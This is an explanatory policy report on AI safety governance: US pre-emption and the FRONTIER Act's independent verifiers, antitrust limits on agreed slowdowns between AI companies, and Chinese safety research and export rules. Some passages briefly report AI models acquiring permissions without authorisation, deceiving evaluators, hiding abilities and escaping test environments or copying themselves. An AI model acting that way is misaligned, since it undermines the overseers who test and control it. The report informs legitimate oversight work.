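US federal politicians have tried as hard to limit state AI laws as to write their own. A federal law can pre-empt, or override, state rules on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

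In December 2025 President Trump tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His executive order told the Commerce Department to withhold some of its $42.5 billion in broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Illinois and California still passed their audit laws later that year.

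The administration's interest in testing grew after Mythos. On May 4, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that officials were considering having intelligence and cybersecurity agencies vet models before release, though not necessarily block them. A draft order published by Politico would have given the government 90 days with each model. PPC Land reports that Trump was due to sign it in late May but delayed after the industry objected. In the version he signed on June 2, the government asks for a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

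Developers can decline to take part. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) treats the order as a continuation of the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Government testers could do useful work in a month, which has about 21 working days, close to what the EU's code considers adequate for an external evaluation. But the benchmarking process that the United States has run since June is classified, so outside researchers can't learn from its results.

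The White House Accord followed on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It may matter most at Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code but has now at least publicly promised to accept outside review. Because the companies promised either an auditor or an evaluator, each can choose to have its paperwork checked instead of its models tested.

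### Who would test under the FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would turn some of these promises into duties. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have made CAISI permanent. CAISI would also have certified the IVOs that audited developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The sponsors later split up the draft, and the part about catastrophic risks became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

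The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license and oversee private IVOs, but it doesn't mention CAISI. A separate draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would establish a federal AI centre by statute. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, CAISI would still have no legal foundation and could lose influence to the new office.

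The FRONTIER Act would introduce two kinds of outside check on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
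| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Examiner | A competent third party, with no licence | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

Independent verification would go further than anything in Illinois's law, because an independent verification organisation (IVO) could conclude that a company had kept all its promises and was still dangerous. The bill defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is awkward for safety specialists to judge, because a biologist, for example, may be able to estimate whether a model would help someone make a virus but has no special knowledge of how much it might add to economic growth.

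An IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an accident. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

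Only the Secretary could then stop the company. A provisional order could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and a final order could do so for 90 days at a time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. A total suspension might also prevent researchers from studying the model that most needed it. The Secretary could avoid this by exempting safety tests, since the bill allows orders limited to particular purposes.

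Developers would still choose and pay their IVOs, but each IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, so it would have a reason to be strict that bond-rating agencies lacked. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether METR's free use of developers' models was compatible with independence.

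A three-person nonprofit would probably struggle to qualify as an IVO, but it could work as a subcontractor, running only the tests it knows. It would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality as the IVO that hired it.

The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries resulting from wilful misconduct. That would ease the insurance problem for the worst disasters. The protection probably wouldn't cover a test that broke into a company's servers and did $2 million of damage, because the bill sets the same high threshold for a catastrophe as SB 53. It is unclear whether a subcontractor would be protected too.

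### Would pre-emption create or remove work?

In return for these duties, the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the same areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The June draft's pre-emption would have expired after three years, but the bill's has no end date. It seems intended to cover laws already in force, since Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. However, the word "new" might be read to spare such laws.

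California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws such as its unfair competition law. SB 53's whistleblower protections also seem to fall outside the three subjects. But California could not carry out its November proposal for compulsory independent testing of the largest developers. Its register of auditors might survive in law but be used much less, because there would be few state rules on catastrophic risk to audit companies against.

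Supporters expect the bill to increase demand for independent work. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, predicts "a competitive market of independent verifiers". The bill's requirements give his prediction some support. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would fall below Illinois's revenue threshold but need a federal audit. The biggest developers would also have to buy an assessment that no state currently requires.

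Opponents of the June draft worried more about what states could no longer do. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls state legislators a "backstop" while Congress has stalled. Every American audit requirement so far has come from a state, which supports his point. The bill would also let one federal official, the Under Secretary, shrink the market. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, and could delay issuing licences. Such a delay would postpone the requirement for very large developers to use an IVO, which would start a year after the first IVO with spare capacity got its licence.

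If the FRONTIER Act passed as written and the government carried it out promptly, it would probably create more work for independent evaluators than the state laws it replaced. Pre-emption without federal duties, which the Senate rejected in 2025, would only remove work. The bill could temporarily have the same effect, because it sets no delay for pre-emption but gives developers at least a year before they need a published framework or an audit. In the meantime, the framework that SB 53 already requires might be unenforceable. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

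## Competition law and safety agreements between AI companies

Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could order a developer to hold back a dangerous model. Developers might also agree among themselves to slow down, but that could break competition law. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He conceded that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

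*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, mentions that companies could slow down together by limiting the computing power used in training, the kinds of training run, and the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that succeeded at a certain share of hacking tasks would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer could release it or train it further.

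### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any harm or had a good purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits.

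Companies that violate section 1 of the Sherman Act can face criminal charges, and anyone they injure can sue for three times the loss. But the section applies only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a model doesn't violate it.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". Companies can defend an agreement by proving that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

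### Sharing reports of flaws

Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that gets past its model's safeguards and suspects it would also work on Google's. If Anthropic tells Google, both can fix the flaw, and each still chooses its own prices, features and release dates. American courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, and this one would be easy to defend.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that companies could generally share information about cyber threats. Mondaq notes that their statement concerned technical details, such as the signature of an attack, rather than prices or strategic plans. A 2015 statute exempted some of these exchanges from antitrust law. The statute has an expiry date, which Congress has had to extend, so a company relying on it should check that it is still in force.

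AI developers already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement under which they can tell each other about exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

Reports about dangerous abilities carry the most legal risk of the three. News that a rival's unreleased model can help design a virus also reveals how advanced the model is. The reporting company could reduce the risk by describing the ability and the test that found it, while leaving out the release date and how it trained the model. The companies don't publish these reports, so outsiders can't judge how much they share or how carefully.

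### Adopting a common evaluation standard

A common test can help competition. If every developer ran the same biology test and published the score, customers could compare models more easily. But companies can also use a safety standard to keep out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of a fire safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused to give Allied Tube, one of the steel companies, immunity from antitrust law. Large AI developers could similarly exclude rivals by choosing a test that costs millions of dollars to run, or one that no openly released model could pass.

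Competitors can also break competition law by agreeing not to exceed a legal standard. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) recalls a 2021 case in which the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had avoided competing to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a common design for the pipe through which drivers add exhaust-cleaning fluid.

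AI companies could probably agree in the same way on how to measure a model's dangers, and perhaps on a minimum score. An agreement not to exceed that minimum would resemble the carmakers' cartel and end the competition on safety that Amodei calls a "race to the top".

### Delaying releases together

An agreed delay is the riskiest of the three arrangements because courts care most about competitors giving up their independent decisions. A company that receives a report of a flaw can still decide for itself what to do about it. A common test puts some pressure on that decision, and an agreement to delay removes the choice. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreed delay as a restriction on output, which is illegal per se.

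A safety motive might not save an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the association could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they said that racing each other made them careless.

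Developers who agree to delay AI models for safety could argue that the agreement is not illegal per se, because courts generally reserve that category for practices they know well, and no court appears to have judged such an agreement. Two developers might also tie the delay to a joint project, for example by agreeing not to release certain models until they had finished building a shared defence against misuse. A judge might then assess the delay under the rule of reason. Even so, American courts mainly weigh effects on competition, and it is unclear how they would count a benefit to people who never bought the product but were spared a disaster.

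That argument fits more obviously into European law, where the test includes technical progress and benefits to consumers. The companies would still have to prove that the delay was indispensable and that enough competition remained. The last condition would be hard to meet if all the leading developers joined.

The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a proposed class action that four subscribers filed on September 18. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when the heads of the other three publicly supported Amodei's essay on September 12, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

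The plaintiffs must prove that there was an agreement, and praising an essay is not the same as promising to delay a product. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. In an American court, the plaintiffs can present this as the beginning of a conspiracy, but under Article 101 the companies could cite it to show that an agreement was indispensable, since none of them would stop alone.

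Conditional promises also carry some risk, because the FTC has taken action against companies that invited competitors to collude, even when nobody accepted. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company as saying it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. A public statement about safety is a less obvious target than a private offer to raise prices, but a cautious lawyer would want to review the wording before the company released it.

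### How companies could get an answer in advance

US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on working with competitors in December 2024, asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral. Evan Miller nonetheless argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

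AI companies that work together on safety research can limit their antitrust liability under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of their written agreement, anyone who later sues them over the notified conduct can recover only the actual loss, rather than the usual three times that amount. On a loss of $10 million, the partners would pay $10 million instead of $30 million. The Act also guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying joint research project under the rule of reason, which means weighing its effects on competition rather than treating it as automatically illegal.

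The Act would suit a joint laboratory that studied how to detect deceptive models, but not a general slowdown. Its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the partners' other research or the sale of products they developed separately.

Companies could also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 CyberPoint, a security company, got a favourable letter about a system for sharing reports of cyberattacks. The department can later change its position, and a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

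The European Commission offers informal guidance on new questions of competition law. In 2025 it wrote to reassure port operators who wanted to buy electric equipment together. It could do the same for AI companies that want to use a common test, though its letters do not bind national courts.

The Defense Production Act comes closer to what Amodei wants. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements that help national defence, and gives the participating companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying them out. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. For an agreement to slow down, the president would have to support the slowdown, and the attorney general would have to find, before approval, that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

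Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow new exemption from competition law for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract American firms' technology, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a report, based on one unnamed source, that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would help with the information sharing that is already easiest to defend and would not permit joint delays.

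In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for legislation, including limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together, even for a rule they could not lawfully agree on in private.

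### What the authorities have said

US antitrust officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, was more welcoming and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq reports that the department is considering new guidance.

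Two senior Biden administration officials also thought an exemption was unnecessary. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said existing law could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. The EU's antitrust chief says competition reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

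The companies disagree about what exemption from competition law they need, if any. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Lehane could be right that the talks don't need a waiver, even if a slowdown would need an exemption.

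### Does the law discourage useful cooperation?

In March 2026 Lawfare published an argument that fear of antitrust enforcement discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety. A company's lawyers may advise against a harmless meeting because they can't be sure where it will lead, and defending a class action is expensive even if the company wins. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine how developers can collaborate on safety standards.

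There is little direct evidence that competition law has prevented cooperation. The Forum's members share information, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. OpenAI's willingness to hold talks without a waiver also suggests that legal fears do not deter companies from all discussion. The argument that the law deters cooperation is much stronger for agreed delays, where the legal danger is real and companies have an obvious reason to avoid taking part. New guidance on sharing information would cost little to produce and might reassure companies' lawyers, but it would not make a joint delay legal.

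### Safety as a cover for a cartel

Smaller competitors suspect that the largest companies want to protect themselves. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, objected to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. In Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), David Sacks accuses the companies of wanting to "form a cartel".

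A slowdown could favour the leaders even if they were sincere about safety. If developers agreed to increase their training computing power by no more than 50% a year, a leader with 10 units could grow to 15 in the first year, while a smaller rival with 2 units could grow only to 3. The gap between them would widen from 8 units to 12. The leaders would also save money on training while continuing to charge their customers.

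An agreement that restrained only the leading companies would work poorly as a cartel, because other companies could catch up. But the leaders would then have a reason to ask the government to restrain their rivals too, and Ferguson worries about this combination of private agreement and government restriction. An exemption from competition law could reduce the danger by covering only models above a stated level of risk, expiring after a year or two, and requiring officials to attend the meetings and publish what the companies agreed.

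### The nonprofit's meeting

The companies that wanted to meet the three-person nonprofit planned to agree to hold back any model that failed its test. The nonprofit should probably decline the meeting. It can publish the test, recommend a pass mark and let each company decide separately what to do if its model fails. If the nonprofit passes promises between companies, a court could treat it as a participant in the agreement, even though it sells no models.

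Embedded evaluators face a similar problem. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI and could learn when each plans to release its next model. Telling either company about the other's plans would breach confidentiality and might help them coordinate. An evaluator in that position could assign different staff to each company and keep release dates out of any document that both companies will read.

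## Rules for AI safety research in China

Amodei's proposed safety agreement would cover companies in democratic countries, so it would leave out Chinese developers. Their models are not far behind American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, roughly matches American frontier models from about six months earlier, according to a joint US and British evaluation that Lawfare describes. Safety research in China therefore matters to people elsewhere, but both Chinese and American rules make it difficult for them to take part in it.

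### Who does the research

The largest organisations doing AI safety research in China are state-owned or state-backed, according to Nick Corvino in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a dedicated safety programme but also releases its own models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) builds models too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a large think tank within the industry ministry, runs safety assessments that companies can register for. None of the three works mainly on safety, so safety projects compete with their other work for money.

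In February 2025, Tsinghua University, BAAI and other institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that the last word of CnAISDA's Chinese name means "network". That is a more accurate description than "association", because CnAISDA has no budget of its own and its members' staff do its work. It is therefore better equipped to represent China at a summit than to run a long series of tests.

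Few AI safety groups in China are independent. The best known abroad is Concordia AI, in Beijing, which runs its own evaluations of frontier models. In May 2026 it reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Concordia AI staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October.

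Chinese developers publish few results of their own safety tests. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, found safety results for 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine of the 31 had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

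That percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are. Arab 48 explains that SemiAnalysis counted a model's other sizes and versions as separate releases and did not apply the main model's results to them. The firm also gave no comparable figure for American developers. But it found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a frontier text model covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

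### Tests before a chatbot opens

Chinese law requires the most testing just before a company opens a chatbot to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the cyberspace regulator. The rules exempt organisations that don't offer their AI to the public in China, so a university can build and test a model in its laboratory without filing it.

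TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, described the assessment in a 2024 document. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, so that companies can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

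A company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, which gives commercial testing firms a market. However, most of the 31 risks have little to do with dangerous abilities or behaviour the developer did not intend. The list begins with content that violates "core socialist values". *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) says Chinese regulation generally targets political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders and "wrong" answers about Taiwan. A chatbot could pass the assessment and still help someone hack a power station. China's first national standards on AI security, released in final form in 2025, also concentrated on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

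### Guidance on loss of control

TC260 has gone further in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it first published in 2024 and has revised every September since. The 2026 version warns that models may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. METR and Apollo Research study much the same problems. But according to SemiAnalysis, the framework imposes no compulsory duties based on what a model can do. So a Chinese developer must check whether its chatbot will produce banned political content, but need not check whether its model can escape from a test environment.

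The Cybersecurity Law's new AI clause, Article 20, in force since January 2026, does not close this gap. Under it, the state supports basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, and promotes building infrastructure (HSF Kramer, 2025). The article also provides for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that the clause introduces no new legal requirements. A ministry could cite it when funding safety research, but an evaluator can't use it to demand access to a model.

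Work on standards may eventually lead to binding rules. In 2026 a major standards body published a 90-page report on AI agents that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. However, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

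### How much research there is

Concordia AI collects papers and preprints on frontier AI safety from Chinese research groups. In its 2024 report, it counted nearly 15 a month and identified 11 key groups. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, and by then listed 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

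The two most recent counts each cover a single month, and a conference deadline can distort a monthly count. The growth since 2024 looks too large for a deadline to explain, unless Concordia also widened its definition of safety research. The counts also don't show how good the papers were or whether any developer used them.

Chinese safety evaluations have moved closer to the subjects that Western evaluators study. Concordia noted in 2024 that they increasingly covered power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse, as well as bias and offensive content. It found less work on interpreting the internals of frontier models, although its 2026 newsletters include papers on that too.

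### Whether state leadership helps

Corvino argues that a state-led system narrows the research. In the United States, a graduate can join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a developer considers important. China has few such jobs, and he says independent safety work there has "basically no money". Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, mostly from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States. China's Charity Law also places charitable work under the Communist Party's leadership, and this encourages donors to stay with approved causes such as schools and hospitals.

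Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium says on the Trivium China Podcast, in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning much more regulation. State researchers are close to the people who would write it. Zhou Bowen, for example, runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, so a finding from his laboratory could reach a national standard quickly, whereas California's legislators spent years trying to pass an audit requirement and still don't have one.

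Each view may be right about a different kind of work. A state laboratory is well placed to test for risks that officials already recognise, and Corvino himself calls the work of these bodies impactful. Such a laboratory is less likely to support an unfashionable theory or an investigation that might embarrass a favoured company. The growth in papers doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it can't show which projects never found a sponsor.

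### Paying a Chinese partner

Suppose the three-person nonprofit wants to test Kimi K3's hacking abilities with a university in Shanghai and offers $30,000 towards the cost. Under China's Overseas NGO Law, in force since 2017, a foreign nonprofit can carry out or fund activities in China only through one of two official routes. One is to register an office, but this requires an official sponsor and police approval, which is unrealistic for three people with one project.

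The nonprofit could instead run a temporary activity through an eligible Chinese partner, such as a public university. The university would get any approvals it needed and file the project with the police at least 15 days before it began. The university would receive the $30,000 in its bank account and have to account for the money separately. The filing would cover up to a year.

The law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, hospitals and scientific research institutes to other rules, so an American university could probably avoid the filing. The nonprofit could argue that it is a scientific institute too, but it should ask the Shanghai team to check with the authorities before relying on that. If the nonprofit sent no money and did its share of the work at home, it might not be carrying out an activity in China at all.

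The law seems to have had a large effect on funding. Shawn Shieh, a researcher whom Corvino cites, found that many Chinese nonprofits got 80–90% of their money from abroad before the law and 80–90% from Chinese sources some years after it. The finding covers nonprofits in many fields, so it doesn't measure how much money AI safety groups lost.

### Taking results out of China

The university then has to send its results abroad. Rules from 2024 waive the usual export procedures for data from academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or "important data", a broad category of information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. Researchers need not apply for a security assessment for important data unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that their data is important. The prompts and scores from a hacking test should therefore be fairly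 easy to share. If the partners had studied how a chatbot affects 200 patients, the university would have to file a standard contract with the regulator or obtain a certification before sending the patients' health records abroad.

Security flaws are harder to share. A 2021 regulation forbids telling anyone abroad, except the product's supplier, the details of an unpublished flaw in a network product. If Kimi K3 found a new flaw in a Chinese router during the test, the Shanghai team could report it to the manufacturer but couldn't tell the nonprofit. The team also generally couldn't publish the flaw before a fix was available.

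It is unclear whether a way around Kimi K3's own safeguards would count as a security flaw under China's rules. If it did, the rules would restrict what the person who found it may say. American researchers face a similar question, but in the United States calling a problem a security flaw can help protect the person who finds it.

The state also influences what developers disclose. Z.ai published a list of vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, which the company said were all already public. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Z.ai later took the list down and said future findings would go through state databases. Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. If a Chinese developer had an accident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, foreign evaluators might never hear about it.

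### China's new controls on exporting models

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or safety. Exporters have had to register such transfers since the day of the announcement, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

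Kimi K3 exceeds the two-trillion limit, but the proposal does not cover technology that is already public, so the nonprofit can keep using its downloaded copy. Under the proposal, the Shanghai team would need a licence to send the weights of an unreleased successor abroad, but foreigners could use the model through an API, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. API access would let them send prompts, but not look inside the model or retrain it.

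Some of the controls would cover safety research. The draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at escaping test environments or copying itself, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave in order to study it, and the Shanghai team couldn't share such a model abroad if it had become too good at escaping or copying itself. Highly capable tools for detecting AI-generated content would need a licence.

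### American restrictions

The nonprofit also has to follow American export controls. These generally don't apply to published research, but evaluators often keep their test questions private, and sending them to China is then an export. Most questions would not need a licence, but those containing detailed weapons information might.

The choice of partner matters more. The US Commerce Department's Entity List includes BAAI, one of the main institutions behind CnAISDA, as well as Z.ai and several Chinese universities. An American generally needs a licence to send these organisations unpublished technology or software, so the nonprofit should check that its partner isn't listed before emailing the test software.

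The Shanghai team would have trouble running the same test on an American model, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also blocked foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). American chip controls also leave Chinese researchers short of computing power. Nearly every AI researcher whom Lawfare's contributors met in China complained that companies there lacked it.

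American research-security rules don't prohibit joint papers, but applicants for federal grants must disclose foreign positions and funding, and people in certain foreign talent programmes can't work on the funded projects. Such rules may also discourage collaboration that they allow. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, Yu Xie and colleagues found that about 65% worried about collaborating with China. The survey covered many fields besides AI and ran from December 2021 to March 2022. In February 2022, the Justice Department ended a programme of prosecutions that had alarmed many of these scientists.

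Government evaluators may face restrictions too. In October 2026 the US government ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). CAISI is part of a civilian agency and has to use Chinese models to test them, so it would need an exception. A month earlier, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Officials could use that channel to exchange warnings that researchers can't legally share with each other.

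The three researchers can avoid most of these rules if they and the Shanghai team each download Kimi K3, run the same published test on their own computers and exchange only the scores. No money would cross the border, and neither side would send the other a model or details of an unpublished flaw. They could check each other's findings on public models, but they would have to leave unreleased models to each country's own testers.
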